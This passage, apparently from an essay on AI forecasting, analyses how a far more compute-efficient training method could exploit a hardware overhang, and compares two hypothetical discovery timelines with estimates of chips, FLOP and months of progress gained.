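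Hooker's argument also suggests why a good method might still be undiscovered. Researchers could have tried it, found that it ran badly on the available chips and moved on. But such a method would be unlikely to cause a sudden jump in capabilities, because the chips already in data centres would not suit it.

### When a discovery could take effect at once

A discovery would most plausibly raise capabilities quickly if the new method ran well on existing chips and needed far less computation than deep learning. Researchers could test it in full on a few machines, so the need for near-frontier experiments or three-month training runs would not slow them down. Any developer with a large data centre would already own much more computing power than the method needed. AI forecasters call this a hardware overhang.

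Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like system would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which suggests the overhang could be large. A developer that can do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days has the equivalent of about 13,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP a second. Those chips could do the arithmetic for one such system in 26 minutes, but training would take longer because a learner has to process much of its experience in order. The developer could instead train more than a thousand versions at once, each on ten chips for about three weeks, and choose the best. If each finished system needed as much computing power as a consumer graphics card provides, the same chips could then run over 100,000 copies.

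The overhang also grows over time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, there would be about 11 times as many chips for a discovery made two years from now as for one made today.

This argument depends on how efficient the method is and on nothing else becoming scarce. A system that learns from experience might need realistic environments or laboratory results that don't exist yet. Companies also already use most of their chips, so they would have to give up experiments or paying customers to free some up, though a discovery of this size would be a good reason to do so.

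### Two timelines

Two hypothetical discoveries show how much these details matter. Both would make training 100 times as efficient at 10^26 FLOP, and the developer's chips could complete a run of that size in 90 days. The times for tuning and preparation are guesses.

The first discovery works only at large scale. It matches the old method at 10^24 FLOP, and its relative efficiency is proportional to the computation used.

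| Computation used by the new method | Time on the developer's chips | Computation the old method needs for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 13 minutes | 10^20 FLOP |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 hours | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP | 22 hours | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 days | 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 10^28 FLOP |

In the first week, the new method does worse than the old one in every test. A team that tests at only one size drops it, but a team that tests at several sizes sees the disadvantage shrink from 100-fold to 10-fold as the tests get larger, and expects the curves to cross at 10^24 FLOP. It spends the next month on tests at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the largest produces a model as good as the best the old method could train with the full 10^26 FLOP. Preparing the full run takes another month and the run itself takes three, so the 100-fold gain reaches users about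 five months after the idea.

This pattern is much steeper than any that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If the new method's advantage grew only as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a 100-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP would be almost 3-fold at 10^22, which a careful 13-minute test could reveal. A gain this large can go undetected in small tests only if it grows exceptionally fast or starts abruptly.

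The second discovery cuts the computation needed for training 100-fold at every size. The training script that Karpathy's agent tuned takes 1.8 hours to reach GPT-2's level, and the new method would do it in about a minute. Researchers would probably suspect a mistake and repeat the test that afternoon. Within a week or so, they could match the old method's best model with a run of 10^24 FLOP. A nine-day run would then give them a model with ten times the effective compute of the old best, about three weeks after the discovery. The full 100-fold gain would take a 90-day run, but if experiments use 90 per cent of the developer's research computation, moving all those chips to the new run could cut it to nine days.

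At Forethought's six-month doubling time for the period before AI automates research, a 100-fold gain in efficiency equals about 40 months of progress. The first discovery would deliver that gain after five months of development, putting its owner nearly three years ahead of the trend. The second would deliver a tenfold gain, equal to 20 months of progress, in under a month.

After full automation, the first discovery might bring almost no lead over ordinary progress. With Forethought's median inputs, ordinary progress would produce the same gain in a little under five months if every improvement took effect immediately, or in about seven months if each had to wait for a three-month training round. The second discovery would still briefly outpace ordinary progress, because its first tenfold gain would take three weeks instead of two months or more.

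The fast case is also harder to explain. Thousands of people run experiments on single machines, and a 100-fold gain would be hard for them to miss, so something must have kept them from trying the method. Byrnes's explanation is that a brain-like algorithm may do nothing impressive until nearly all its parts are in place. A gain that appears only at the frontier could have gone unnoticed simply because few companies can afford the tests. For the same reason, a company that found one could keep its lead for longer, while anyone could copy a discovery that works on a single machine as soon as the idea leaked.
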